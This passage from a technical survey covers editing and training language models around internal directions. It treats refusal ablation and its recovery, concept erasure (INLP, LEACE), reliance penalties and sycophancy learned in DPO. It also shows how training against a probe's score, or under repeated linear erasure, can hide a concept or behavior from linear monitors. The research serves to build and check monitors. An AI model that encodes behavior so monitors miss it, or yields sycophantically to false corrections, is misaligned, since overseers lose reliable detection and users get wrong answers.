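These networks are tiny, and their unwanted feature is independent of all the others. The evidence that language models rebuild ablated concepts is less direct. Fine-tuning on a narrow topic shifts a model's activations in a way that reveals the topic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applied CAFT to models fine-tuned this way. Ablation at the middle layer weakened the traces modestly, but substantial traces remained in every model. Training may have rebuilt them along new directions, or they may have occupied directions that the ablation never covered.

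A larger study changed the weights once and then let training proceed without further intervention. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found the refusal direction d in five chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They replaced each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − ddᵀW, so that it could no longer write along d. In two of the models, they removed only part of W's component along d and chose the strength for each layer. In a separate experiment, they strengthened a direction for short answers.

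They then fine-tuned all the weights, either on example answers or with reinforcement learning from a reward model. The example answers came from a general dataset in which, by their estimate, about 0.1 percent of the answers were refusals.

| | Original | After the edit | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests, mean of five models | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
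| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |
| Answer length in tokens, mean of five models | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Training on examples brought back much of the refusal, and in SOLAR all of it. The same training raised the mean refusal rate of unedited models only from 90 to 94 percent, so the large increase in the edited models was a recovery from the edit. Refusal hardly returned under reinforcement learning, where the signal favoring refusal was sparser. Answers mostly stayed short under both kinds of training, perhaps because little in the data rewarded long ones. The amount of opposing data is only a plausible explanation for these results, because the two kinds of training used different datasets and settings, and Glass and colleagues did not vary the share of refusals.

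Training left the edit almost intact. It restored at most 1.9 percent of the matrices' lost strength along d, even in models that had largely gone back to refusing. An earlier version of the study from an ICLR 2026 workshop, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, likewise reports less than 2 percent. Training changed the weights along d 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but these changes were nearly perpendicular to the pattern that the edit had removed, with a mean cosine of 0.071, so they did little to undo it.

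In the two-layer example, a behavior can return while most of an edit remains, even when nothing blocks the gradient. Suppose the developer sets W_u to (0, 0) once, then trains with no projection and with w fixed at (2, 1). W_u grows along w until it reaches (0.4, 0.2), where the prediction again uses x_u with a coefficient of 1. The behavior has then fully returned, with only 20 percent of the removed component restored. The language models regained a far smaller share of the removed component. Glass and colleagues did not trace which other routes the models used to refuse.

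Weight edits can also fail without any further training. Nadaf took a misaligned model, projected the persona subspace out of the matrices that write to the residual stream, and then extracted the subspace again from the edited model. About 97 percent of the newly extracted subspace still lay in the space that the projection should have cleared. Adding the persona directions to the activations brought misalignment back as strongly as in the unedited model. The edit had acted on weight directions that were almost unrelated to the misalignment, so removing a direction from the weights doesn't guarantee removing it from the activations.

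Glass and colleagues expect that the old direction no longer controls refusal in the models that recovered, so ablating it again would not make them comply. They did not test this or measure how well the direction detects refusal. The small recovery in the weights is not enough to tell whether it still can, because a readout with 2 percent of its former range could still rank refusals above other answers and fail only at the old threshold. But if the new weights along d carry something unrelated to refusal, as the low cosine suggests they might, the ranking could also be poor.

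## Erasing every linear trace of a concept

Ablating a few chosen directions still lets a model encode the concept along another one. Concept erasure prevents this by removing everything a linear probe could use, so a linear detector fails on the erased activations even if it worked well before. The activations may still encode the concept in a nonlinear form that later layers can use.

### From adversaries to repeated projection

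Most erasure methods come from fairness research, where the aim was to stop a classifier from using attributes such as an author's gender or age. One early approach trained the classifier against an adversary, a second network that tries to predict the attribute from the classifier's internal representation. The classifier was trained both to do its task and to make the adversary fail. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested whether this removes the attribute. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same representations predicted the attribute substantially above chance. This held for several tasks, attributes and datasets, so an adversary's failure does not show that the attribute has been removed.

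Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the adversary with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works on fixed vectors:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute.
2. Project the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace, where its weights have no effect. For an attribute with two values, this is directional ablation along the weight vector.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and project again.
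4. Stop when no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common value.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. Before INLP, a linear classifier perfectly separated male-biased words from female-biased words. After 35 rounds of projection, its accuracy was 49.3 percent, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 percent. The researchers had expected this, because INLP removes only what linear classifiers can use.

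INLP needs many rounds because each round removes a classifier's filter rather than the concept's pattern. In the earlier example with correlated noise, the concept is still linearly readable after ablating the best probe's direction, so INLP would need a second round. That round would delete everything, including the text's topic, because the example has only two dimensions. Ablating the difference of means, (1, 0), removes the concept's linear trace in one step and keeps the second coordinate.

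*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) found that even in a setup designed to favor learning only the concept's own features, the trained probe put some weight on other features, so removing its direction also removes part of those. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single projection along the difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the similarities between other words less.

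### The closed form and its guarantee

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* why one projection can be enough. They proved that no linear predictor has a lower average loss than a constant one if, and only if, every class has the same mean activation. This holds for any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as squared error or the cross-entropy used in logistic regression.

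The proof that equal means are sufficient takes one step. Let the prediction be b + w·x, let z be the class, and let μ_z be the mean activation of class z. For a convex loss ℓ, Jensen's inequality gives

E[ℓ(b + w·x, z) | z] ≥ ℓ(b + w·μ_z, z).

So within each class, the average loss is at least the loss at the average prediction. If every μ_z equals the overall mean μ, the average prediction is b + w·μ in every class, so a linear predictor does no better than predicting that constant for every example. Equal means are also necessary, because if they differ, logistic regression can lower its loss by giving some weight to the difference.

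LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. Its general formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P projects onto the directions in which the rescaled activations covary with the class labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two classes whose means differ by Δ, and an invertible covariance matrix Σ for all the activations, the formula becomes

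r(x) = x − [ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ)] Δ.

The fraction in brackets is a readout along the filter Σ⁻¹Δ, and the subtraction is along the pattern Δ. LEACE thus uses the better detector to estimate how much of the concept an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along the direction in which the concept changes activations. In the example with correlated noise, this preserves much more than ablation does:

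| | Original | After ablating (1, 0) | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the concept | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (2.5, 2) |
| Without the concept | (−2, −2) | (0, −2) | (−1.5, −2) |
| With the concept | (3, 2) | (0, 2) | (2.5, 2) |
| With the concept | (−1, −2) | (0, −2) | (−1.5, −2) |

Both methods make the two classes coincide, but LEACE moves each activation by 0.5, while ablation moves them by 1 to 3. LEACE can also remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues erased information about a word's part of speech from BERT, an early language model, LEACE eliminated all the linear information by removing 17 dimensions, while INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds and still left some.

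The guarantee applies to the data as a whole, so a linear probe may still recover the concept within a subset. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of gender, which may be unreadable across all professions but readable among nurses. This can happen if a probe's output is higher for men than for women in one profession and lower in another, so that the differences cancel. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies, the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier, a single linear layer, on the erased representations raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

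*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal means also don't force every detector to an AUROC of 0.5, because AUROC measures how well a detector ranks examples, not a convex loss. Suppose four examples with the concept have readouts of −1, −1, −1 and 3, and four without it all have readouts of 0. Both classes average 0, so logistic regression gains nothing from this readout. But its AUROC is 0.25, and a threshold at −0.5 classifies seven of the eight examples correctly. So if a linear detector's AUROC is somewhat above or below 0.5 after LEACE, that doesn't mean the erasure failed.

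### What equal means leave behind

LEACE acts on the class means and may leave other differences between the classes intact. For example, both classes could have normally distributed activations with mean (0, 0) and variance 1 in each coordinate, while the correlation between the two coordinates is 0.8 with the concept and −0.8 without it. The activations with the concept then form a cloud stretched along (1, 1), three times as long as it is wide, and those without it form a cloud of the same shape along (1, −1).

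LEACE would change nothing here because the two classes already have equal means. Every linear readout is symmetric around zero in both classes, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. But the product of the two coordinates averages 0.8 when the concept is present and −0.8 when it is absent, and the sign of that product alone classifies about 80 percent of the examples correctly.

The next layer can make this difference linearly readable with units that compute ReLU(u), which is u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. Since ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) = |u|, four such units are enough to compute

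|h₁ + h₂| − |h₁ − h₂|.

This is positive when the two coordinates have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. A linear detector on these units could therefore pick up a concept that was not linearly detectable one layer earlier.

Removing the nonlinear information as well would be much harder. Belrose and colleagues cite attempts to do this in which protecting against one family of nonlinear classifiers did not protect well against others. They conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the representation, unless the method draws on detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

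### LEACE inside a vision model

These results concern fixed activations. When a model keeps training with the erasure in place, its earlier layers can change the activations that reach the eraser. Fel and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, where a model has to tell landbirds from waterbirds in images of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the standard version, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. Fel and colleagues made this correlation perfect in their 2,066 training images, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. They then tested the model on unseen birds, each shown on both backgrounds.

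Training DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, in the ordinary way gave an accuracy of only 51.6 percent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Fel and colleagues then applied LEACE to the background at block 9 and let the whole model train. Detectors that read the erased activations gave these results:

| Background detector at block 9 | AUROC after training |
|---|---|
| Original linear | 0.44 |
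| Refitted linear | 0.59 |
| Nonlinear, original or refitted | Above 0.98 |

Both linear detectors recovered within two layers. The class means were equal at block 9, but the activations for land and water backgrounds still spread in different directions, as in the example with tilted clouds. A nonlinear probe given only the two main directions of variation reached an AUROC of 0.842. So the erasure prevented linear detection at block 9 but left the background available to later layers. Penalizing the classifier's use of the background gave higher accuracy at this block and kept the original detector at 0.98 or better.

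The original nonlinear probe worked about as well as the refitted one, which suggests that much of the nonlinear information about the background was there before training. The high nonlinear score therefore doesn't show that training moved the background into a nonlinear form. Fitting a nonlinear probe after applying LEACE to the original model would give the baseline needed to tell how much training contributed.

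The model behaved differently when the eraser was at its last layer, where the output went to a linear classifier. Fel and colleagues refitted LEACE after every training step and applied the detectors to the features just before the eraser. In both DINOv2 and ResNet-50, an older type of image model, the original detector kept an AUROC above 0.94 and the refitted linear one stayed above 0.96. Nonlinear probes added at most 0.004. The background was thus still easy to detect just before the eraser, and there was no sign that the model had switched to a nonlinear encoding, which a linear classifier couldn't have used anyway.

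The background's encoding did shift toward the bird's. In DINOv2, the cosine between the difference-of-means directions for background and bird rose from 0.04 to 0.39. Each new erasure of the background therefore removed more of what the classifier needed to recognize the bird.

### Refitting the erasure during training

Refitting the eraser during training also removes any new linear encoding the model has built. Fel and colleagues tested how often to refit in a small network with one ReLU block before the projection and one after it. Every K steps, they found the direction in which the activation covaried with the unwanted feature and projected it out. This made the covariance zero, as LEACE does, so right after each refit no linear predictor of the feature could beat a constant one.

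In the table, R² is the share of the feature's variance that a probe can predict from the projected activations. The last row gives the network's accuracy on its own task after one more fresh erasure.

| | K of 20 or more | K of 10 or less |
|---|---|---|
| R² of a linear probe | 0.90 to 0.93 | At most 0.014 |
| Accuracy after a fresh erasure | About 0.50 | 0.80 |

The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the unwanted feature and 0.652 without it. With slow refits, the network rebuilt a linear encoding between refits. Erasing it again reduced accuracy to chance, for the same reason that a second erasure did damage after a fixed projection. With frequent refits, a linear monitor would have indicated that the erasure worked, but the network could reach its accuracy of 0.80 only by still using the feature. A nonlinear probe recovered the feature with an R² of 0.99.

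This comparison of refit intervals used a single random seed, and the boundary between the two outcomes doesn't seem fixed. In a separate experiment with five seeds and K = 20, the network rebuilt the feature linearly for the first few hundred steps. It then switched to a nonlinear encoding in every run, and within 600 to 800 steps a fresh erasure hardly reduced its accuracy. The linear probe's R² fell to 0.12 to 0.27, while a nonlinear probe's reached 0.95 to 0.96. An interval that seems safe in a short run may therefore produce a nonlinear encoding in a longer one.

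The linear encoding returns quickly because it grows along directions that later layers already read, as it does after a fixed projection. The nonlinear encoding becomes useful only as the block before the projection writes it more strongly and the block after the projection learns to read it. Suppose the nonlinear encoding's effect on the output is its writing strength times its reading strength, and both start at 0.1. Raising the writing strength by 0.1 then adds only 0.01 to the effect, compared with 0.1 for a linear encoding whose reading strength is already 1.

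If refits are rare, the linear encoding lasts long enough to reduce the error, which leaves little training pressure to develop another encoding. Frequent refits keep removing the linear encoding but leave the nonlinear one intact, so it can build up.

### The product that carries the feature

The nonlinear encoding is approximately the unwanted feature multiplied by a feature the network needs for its task. A single ReLU unit already contains a version of this product. Let a be the unit's input from the needed feature and b its input from the unwanted one. Then

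ReLU(a + b) = ½(a + max(|a|, |b|)) + ½(b + ab / max(|a|, |b|)).

The first half doesn't depend on the sign of b. The second half changes sign with b and consists of a linear term and a scaled product. Erasure removes the linear term, b/2, and leaves the product. For a = ±2 and b = ±1, the unit gives these values:

| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | Part that changes sign with b | After removing b/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
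| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last column is positive when a and b have the same sign and negative when they don't. If all four cases are equally common, its average is 0 whether b is 1 or −1, so a linear readout can't predict b from this column alone. A nonlinear layer that also receives a can recover b by flipping the column's sign whenever a is negative.

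A linear output has no way to make that correction. Write x_u for the unwanted feature, c for the part of the activation that carries the product, and β for the coefficient of x_u in the best prediction. With squared loss, if the network otherwise fits the task exactly, its average error for a given input just after an erasure is −βx_u. Reading c with a small weight vector w then changes the loss, to first order, by

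E[−βx_u (w·c)] = −β w·E[x_u c] = 0,

because the erasure has made the covariance between x_u and c zero. A weight that lowers the loss when a is positive raises it equally when a is negative.

Fel and colleagues confirmed this by removing the block after the projection, so that the projected activations fed directly into a linear output. With refits every ten steps, a nonlinear probe could still recover the unwanted feature with an R² of 0.93, but the network's accuracy fell to 0.50 because the linear output couldn't use that information.

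The product appears even without training, because the identity holds for a ReLU unit with any weights. In untrained networks, a nonlinear probe could still read the unwanted feature with an R² of 0.94 to 0.95 after a linear erasure. In the runs with five seeds, training raised the product's share of the activation's typical size from 8 or 9 percent to between 27 and 29 percent, and the next block learned to use it. A nonlinear probe that succeeds after erasure is therefore weak evidence that training has hidden a concept. A better test is whether the behavior survives a fresh linear erasure.

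### Language models

The largest erasures in language models have been done without training the models. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every block of several language models, which they call concept scrubbing. Because each erasure changes what later layers receive, they fitted the erasers one layer at a time, using activations that had already been erased at earlier layers. In LLaMA-7B, scrubbing raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69, so the model depends on linear information about parts of speech. Belrose and colleagues suggested training models under such erasure, but left open whether the models would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly instead.

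Fel and colleagues showed that this can happen in a small network, and wrote that they knew of no earlier work on training under repeated linear erasure. Erasing the concept at every layer might not prevent it, because linear erasers leave the product intact as it passes through the network, and the last block could decode it after the final erasure. The feed-forward blocks of most current language models also multiply two projections of the activation, which should make a product easy to decode.

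The closest evidence from language models shows little sign of this problem. Nonlinear probes added little in the harmfulness experiments, even when Fel and colleagues trained the model against a probe that they refitted after every update. But those runs penalized the probe's score without erasing anything, so later layers could still use linear information about harmfulness. Training therefore put much less pressure on the model to develop a nonlinear encoding than it would if an eraser removed all the linear information.

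A direct test would fine-tune language models on malicious answers, refitting LEACE at a different interval in each run, and compare them with a control model trained the same way without erasure. After training, it would apply a newly fitted erasure to each model and have a judge score the responses before and after. If a model's responses stay malicious after the new erasure, and a nonlinear probe detects malice more accurately in that model than in the control, training has probably produced an encoding that linear detectors at that layer can't monitor.

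## Penalizing reliance on a concept without removing it

Suppose a company trains a model to score résumés and doesn't want the applicant's gender to affect the score. Erasing gender from the activations would also prevent any linear probe from detecting it there. The company could instead let the model represent gender but train it not to use gender when scoring. A linear probe could then still detect gender, but changing only the gender in a résumé wouldn't change the score.

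Fel and colleagues call this kind of dependence "reliance". An outside judge can see that a résumé mentions gender but can't see whether the score depends on it, because the dependence lies in how the model computes the score from its activations. A penalty on reliance therefore has to act on that computation.

### Penalizing sensitivity along a direction

Split the model at some layer. The lower part, the encoder, turns the input into an activation z, and the upper part turns z into a single number s(z), such as the résumé's score. If v is the concept's direction, with length 1, then ∇s(z)·v is how fast the score changes as the activation moves along v. Training minimizes the task loss plus λ times the average of ν², where λ sets the strength of the penalty and ν measures reliance. The two simplest measures are:

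- Gradient: ν = ∇s(z)·v
- Gradient times input: ν = (∇s(z)·v)(z·v)

The idea predates its use on language models. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) proposed penalizing a classifier's sensitivity to a concept's latent factors. *Concept Distillation* (2023) penalized the cosine similarity between the gradient of the loss and a concept direction. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) penalized the squared gradient of an image classifier's output along the direction of a misleading cue, such as a timestamp on a photograph.

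Fel and colleagues compare seven measures, including the two above. If the activations are fixed and the score is linear, s(z) = w·z + b, all seven are zero exactly when w·v = 0. Penalizing any of them then leads to the same best solutions, provided the task can be solved equally well without the concept. The choice of measure matters more when the encoder is also being trained.

Suppose the résumé model encodes gender as z·v = 2 or −2 and gives it a weight of 0.5, so gender moves the score by 1 in either direction. Training could reduce this effect to 0.1 in two ways:

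| | Weight on gender | Gender's encoding | Gradient penalty, ν² | Gradient-times-input penalty, ν² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | ±2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| The score uses gender less | 0.05 | ±2 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| The encoder shrinks gender | 0.5 | ±0.2 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The gradient penalty falls only in the second row, whereas gradient times input falls equally in the second and last rows. In the last row, a gender detector must pick out a signal one tenth as large from everything else that varies along v. If the encoder shrinks the gender signal to zero, gradient times input also reaches zero, and no gender signal remains to detect.

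The gradient penalty also has little or no direct effect on the encoder. If the upper part is built from ReLU units, ∇s(z) depends on z only through which units are on, so the penalty sends no gradient to the layers below. A penalty on gradient times input does send gradient to those layers, through the factor z·v.

Fel and colleagues tested this explanation by scaling the gradient that flowed through z·v while leaving the penalty's value unchanged. When they blocked this gradient or let only a little through, the original detector worked as well as after ordinary training. When they let through more than a critical amount, the detector's AUROC dropped abruptly, and stronger penalties lowered that amount. Blocking this part of the gradient is an easy precaution, but it doesn't stop the task loss from changing the encoder.

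### The same penalty at two layers

In the Waterbirds experiments, the penalty's effect on the background detector depended on where the penalty acted and which measure it used. Accuracy again refers to accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, which was 51.6 percent after ordinary training of the whole model.

| Setup | Accuracy | AUROC of the original background detector |
|---|---|---|
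| Frozen encoder, penalty on its output | Above 94% | Unchanged |
| Whole model trained, penalty at block 9 | 85.9–93.8% | 0.98–1.0 |
| Whole model trained, penalty at the last layer | 93–97.7% | Near 1.0 with three penalties, toward chance with the most accurate ones |

The frozen encoder shows that a model can stop using the background without changing how it represents it. The detector is guaranteed to keep working in this case because the activations can't change.

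At the last layer, three penalties preserved the detector: the gradient, the gradient averaged over random noise, and the change in output when noise moved the activation along v. None of these multiplies by z·v, as gradient times input does. With gradient times input, the average activations for land and water backgrounds merged within each class of bird. Under the most accurate penalties, a refitted nonlinear probe failed along with the original detector, so the encoder had apparently stopped representing the background at that layer rather than hidden it.

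At block 9, even gradient times input left the detector intact, although it also gave the lowest accuracy there. This may be because the several blocks after block 9 can learn to ignore the background, while only a small classifier follows the last layer. The encoder also has fewer layers up to block 9 in which to remove the background, which may contribute. Both explanations need testing at more layers, since two layers of one vision model can't establish a rule about depth.

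### Recomputing the direction during training

Penalizing a fixed direction can encourage the model to encode the concept in other directions. On Waterbirds, accuracy rose under such a penalty, but the background's difference of means turned away from the original direction, toward directions the penalty did not cover. Fel and colleagues therefore recomputed the direction from 128 paired images every 100 training steps in their main experiments.

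How often the direction needs to be recomputed depends on how fast the model re-encodes the background. With gradient times input at the last layer and a new direction every 50 steps, accuracy rose from about 85 to 95 percent after the first update and stayed there. With a new direction every 5,000 steps, the model's reliance on the background grew back between updates, and accuracy dropped temporarily after each update. As with refitting an eraser, each update again pushes the model to find another way to use the background.

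Recomputing the direction makes the penalty more effective but doesn't protect the original detector. The encoder can no longer avoid the penalty by moving the concept to another direction, but when the penalty uses gradient times input, it can still lower the penalty by not encoding the concept at all, as it did at the last layer.

Dreyer and colleagues avoided the problem by freezing every layer up to and including the one they penalized. The direction then stays constant, and so do the activations that a detector at that layer receives for a given input. However, the frozen layers can't adapt to the new data.

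### Choosing the direction to penalize

Like steering and ablation, the penalty should act along the direction in which the activation changes with the concept, rather than the direction that best detects it. In the earlier example with correlated noise, the concept adds (1, 0) to the activation, and the best detector uses the direction (1, −1). Suppose the output is the sum of the two coordinates, so its gradient is w = (1, 1). A gradient penalty along the detector's direction is zero because w·(1, −1) = 0, yet adding the concept still raises the output by 1. Along the difference of means, the penalty is nonzero because w·(1, 0) = 1, so the model is penalized for relying on the concept.

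Fel and colleagues compared the two kinds of direction using a frozen DINOv2 encoder and gradient times input. Penalizing reliance on the difference of means gave about 90 percent accuracy, compared with about 80 percent for a logistic probe fitted to the same balanced examples and 61 to 63 percent for Fisher's discriminant. Accuracy was highest for a range of directions around the difference of means and fell again for directions chosen mainly for high activation variance.

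Dreyer and colleagues inserted the misleading cues into the images themselves, so they could compare each estimated direction with the average change the cue caused. In one of their models, directions based on the correlation between activations and labels had a cosine above 0.9 with that change, while directions from fitted classifiers and regressions were below 0.6. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) attributes the difference to the same kind of unrelated signal as in the example.

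Even a well-chosen single direction may not cover the whole concept. Fel and colleagues arranged a set of chest X-rays so that the presence of a chest drain perfectly predicted a collapsed lung, which meant a classifier could detect the treatment instead of the disease. Penalizing eight directions worked better than penalizing one, perhaps because drains vary in position and course. A detector that reads only one direction could miss some of that variation.

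### Sycophancy learned from neutral-looking data

The main test in language models concerns a form of sycophancy that developers can't easily remove from the training data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual multiple-choice questions and then challenged their correct answers. The share of these answers that OLMo-3-7B changed to wrong ones, its sycophancy rate, rose from 12 to 32 percent during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make a chosen response more likely relative to a rejected one.

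About half of the preference data paired chosen responses from Qwen3-32B with rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. On this test, Qwen3-32B is 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on only these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35 percent, while swapping the chosen and rejected responses produced 0.6 percent. Training the model to imitate the chosen responses caused less than half of the increase that DPO did. The model was apparently learning from the difference between the two models that wrote the responses, which is barely visible in any single response.

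That would explain why filtering failed. Only 11 examples in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in to a false correction. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 examples that a probe had linked to sycophancy, with little effect. Fel and colleagues used a language model to judge the responses. It labeled less than 1 percent of the data sycophantic, and more of those responses were rejected than chosen. Removing 30,000 pairs selected by their own probe reduced sycophancy only slightly.

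Fel and colleagues then repeated the DPO training with a gradient-times-input penalty after block 17 of the model's 32. It penalized reliance on a concept direction in computing the preference margin, which measures how much more the model favors the chosen response than the rejected one. They computed the direction from conversations in which the model before DPO had either given in or held firm, subtracting the average activation of the replies that held firm from the average of those that gave in.

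The penalty kept sycophancy near its level before DPO and preserved nearly all of DPO's gains on six benchmarks. It also worked on OLMo models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Preventative steering along the same direction was moderately successful. Filtering, inoculation prompting and lowering the reward for sycophantic responses did no better than a lower learning rate, which reduces sycophancy by reducing everything the model learns. Penalties based on noise or on swapping readouts between examples also failed, so the form of the penalty mattered.

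The linear analysis doesn't explain why steering partly works. If the output has a trainable constant term, that term can absorb the effect of adding the same vector to every activation, much like the learned offset described earlier, so the best weight on the concept doesn't change. Steering can have more effect in a language model, which isn't linear, but only the penalty targets the weight directly.

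### How well the sycophancy detector survived

Fel and colleagues tested the detector during one training run of the 7-billion-parameter model in which they recomputed the penalized direction every ten steps. The AUROC of the original difference of means fell from 0.981 to 0.931, meaning that it misranked about 7 in 100 pairs of sycophantic and firm replies, up from about 2. A refitted linear probe separated the examples perfectly throughout.

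There is no matching measurement from ordinary DPO, so the drop could largely be the kind of drift Duan found after ordinary fine-tuning. The single run also includes no AUROC for preventative steering, so it is unclear which method better preserves the detector.

The test was also easy. It used 96 matched pairs of templated replies, such as an apology for a mistake or a statement that the model stands by its answer. The detector read the words before the answer letter, and five templates of each kind give a refitted probe many differences in wording to use. The probe's perfect score shows that the model still distinguishes giving in from holding firm, but subtler sycophancy in the model's own replies could be much harder to detect.

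In another experiment, Fel and colleagues copied blocks from a model trained with the penalty into the one trained with ordinary DPO. Copying five consecutive blocks ending at or just after the penalized layer transferred up to 76 percent of the reduction in sycophancy, while copying single blocks after that layer transferred none. This suggests the detector is vulnerable because the penalty worked largely by changing the blocks that produce the detector's input, although it was meant to change how the output depends on that input. Freezing those blocks would preserve the detector but might lose much of the reduction in sycophancy, unless ordinary DPO also has to change them to make the model sycophantic.

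### Whether leaving the concept in place is enough

A reliance penalty allows a model to keep a concept readable but does not reward it for doing so. The model can satisfy the objective equally well if its output ignores the concept or, under some measures, if its encoder drops the concept. If the penalty uses a fixed direction, the model can also satisfy it by moving the concept to a different direction. The results at block 9 and on OLMo suggest that the original detector often survives a penalty in the middle of a network, where later layers may still need the concept for other purposes. The last-layer results show that the detector does not always survive. Its survival is guaranteed only if the layers below it are frozen, and only for fixed inputs.

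A detector that still works after training also can't show whether the penalty succeeded, since a gender probe should work equally well on a fair résumé model and a biased one. To find out, the developer has to change the concept in the input, for example by swapping the gender in a résumé or the background behind a bird, and see whether the output changes.

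## Training on a detector's own score

A reliance penalty suits a concept that the model may represent but shouldn't use. To stop a behavior itself, such as giving harmful answers or cheating, a developer can more directly train the model until a detector of that behavior gives it a low score. Steering and ablation use the detector's direction but don't include its readout in the loss. The low readout after preventative steering, for example, was a side effect of the offset that the weights had learned. Here the readout is the loss, so training favors any change that lowers it, even if the behavior stays the same.

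### Changing the text or changing the activations

Let π_θ(y|x) be the probability that a model with weights θ writes response y to prompt x. Let q_θ(y) be the score that a detector computes from the model's activations on that response. The expected score is

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) q_θ(y).

Both factors depend on the weights, so the product rule gives a gradient with two terms:

∇J = E[q_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)] + E[∇q_θ(y)].

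Following the first term downhill makes high-scoring responses less likely. Following the second changes the activations so that the same words get a lower score. Fel and colleagues use a more general version of this formula, which scores every token, to distinguish three arrangements:

- **Gradient through the score.** Training uses the second term, either alone or together with the first.
- **Score as a reward.** A reinforcement-learning algorithm treats the score as a fixed number attached to each response and uses only the first term. The detector still reads the current model, so its scores can drift as the weights change, but training doesn't push them down directly.
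- **Frozen copy.** A copy of the model from before training reads each response, and the detector scores the copy's activations. The copy's weights never change, so the second term is zero and the score depends only on the text. This requires running a second model on every response.

A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p = 0.5 and a harmless one otherwise. The detector's score is s = 2 for the harmful answer and 0 for the harmless one, so the expected score is J = ps. Training adjusts s directly and p through its log-odds. The gradient of J is p with respect to s and p(1 − p)s with respect to the log-odds. Training takes six steps of size 1, and s stops changing if it reaches 0.

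| Terms used | Probability of a harmful answer | Score of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2 |
| Second only | 50% | 0 |
| Both | 20% | 0.1 |
| First only | 10% | 2 |

With the second term alone, the score becomes perfect but the behavior doesn't change. With both terms, the behavior improves less than with the first alone, because the gradient that changes the behavior is proportional to s, the detector's score for harmful answers, and shrinks as s falls.

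In the example, the behavior and the score have separate parameters, but in a language model they share weights. Later layers compute the next word from the activations that the detector reads, so pushing those activations away from harmfulness may also change what the model writes. An update meant only to change the text can also move the activations and weaken the detector.

### Frozen probes and updated probes

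Libon and colleagues, in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), tested the case that looks worst in the example, with the second term alone. They wanted to make two models harmless: Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no safety training to speak of, and a Llama 3 8B Instruct that had lost its refusals through directional ablation. At each step, the model answered eight harmful and eight benign prompts. A probe z(h) = w·h + b, positive for harmful text, scored every token of the answers at layer 19. The loss was

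L = (1/|T|) Σ_{t∈T} max(0, 1 + z(h_t)) + β KL(p_base ‖ p_θ),

where T is the set of answer tokens. The first part is a hinge loss, which pushes a token's score down until it reaches −1 and then stops. The second part penalizes the model for departing from its original predictions on ordinary conversations, which protects its general abilities.

Libon and colleagues kept the probe frozen in some runs, and in others updated it after every training step using 1,500 labeled answers run through the current model. They also tried a set of 16 nonlinear probes instead of the single linear one. The table gives harm scores on 40 held-out prompts, where a judge rated from 0 to 1 how far each answer helped with a harmful request. It also gives the AUROC of a linear probe refitted from scratch after training.

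| Probe used in training | Harm score, Mistral | Harm score, Llama | Refitted AUROC, Mistral | Refitted AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Linear, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Linear, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 16 nonlinear, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Frozen probes failed as the example predicts. The probe loss went to zero while the models remained quite harmful, because the calibration shift described earlier moved both harmful and harmless answers to the safe side of the boundary.

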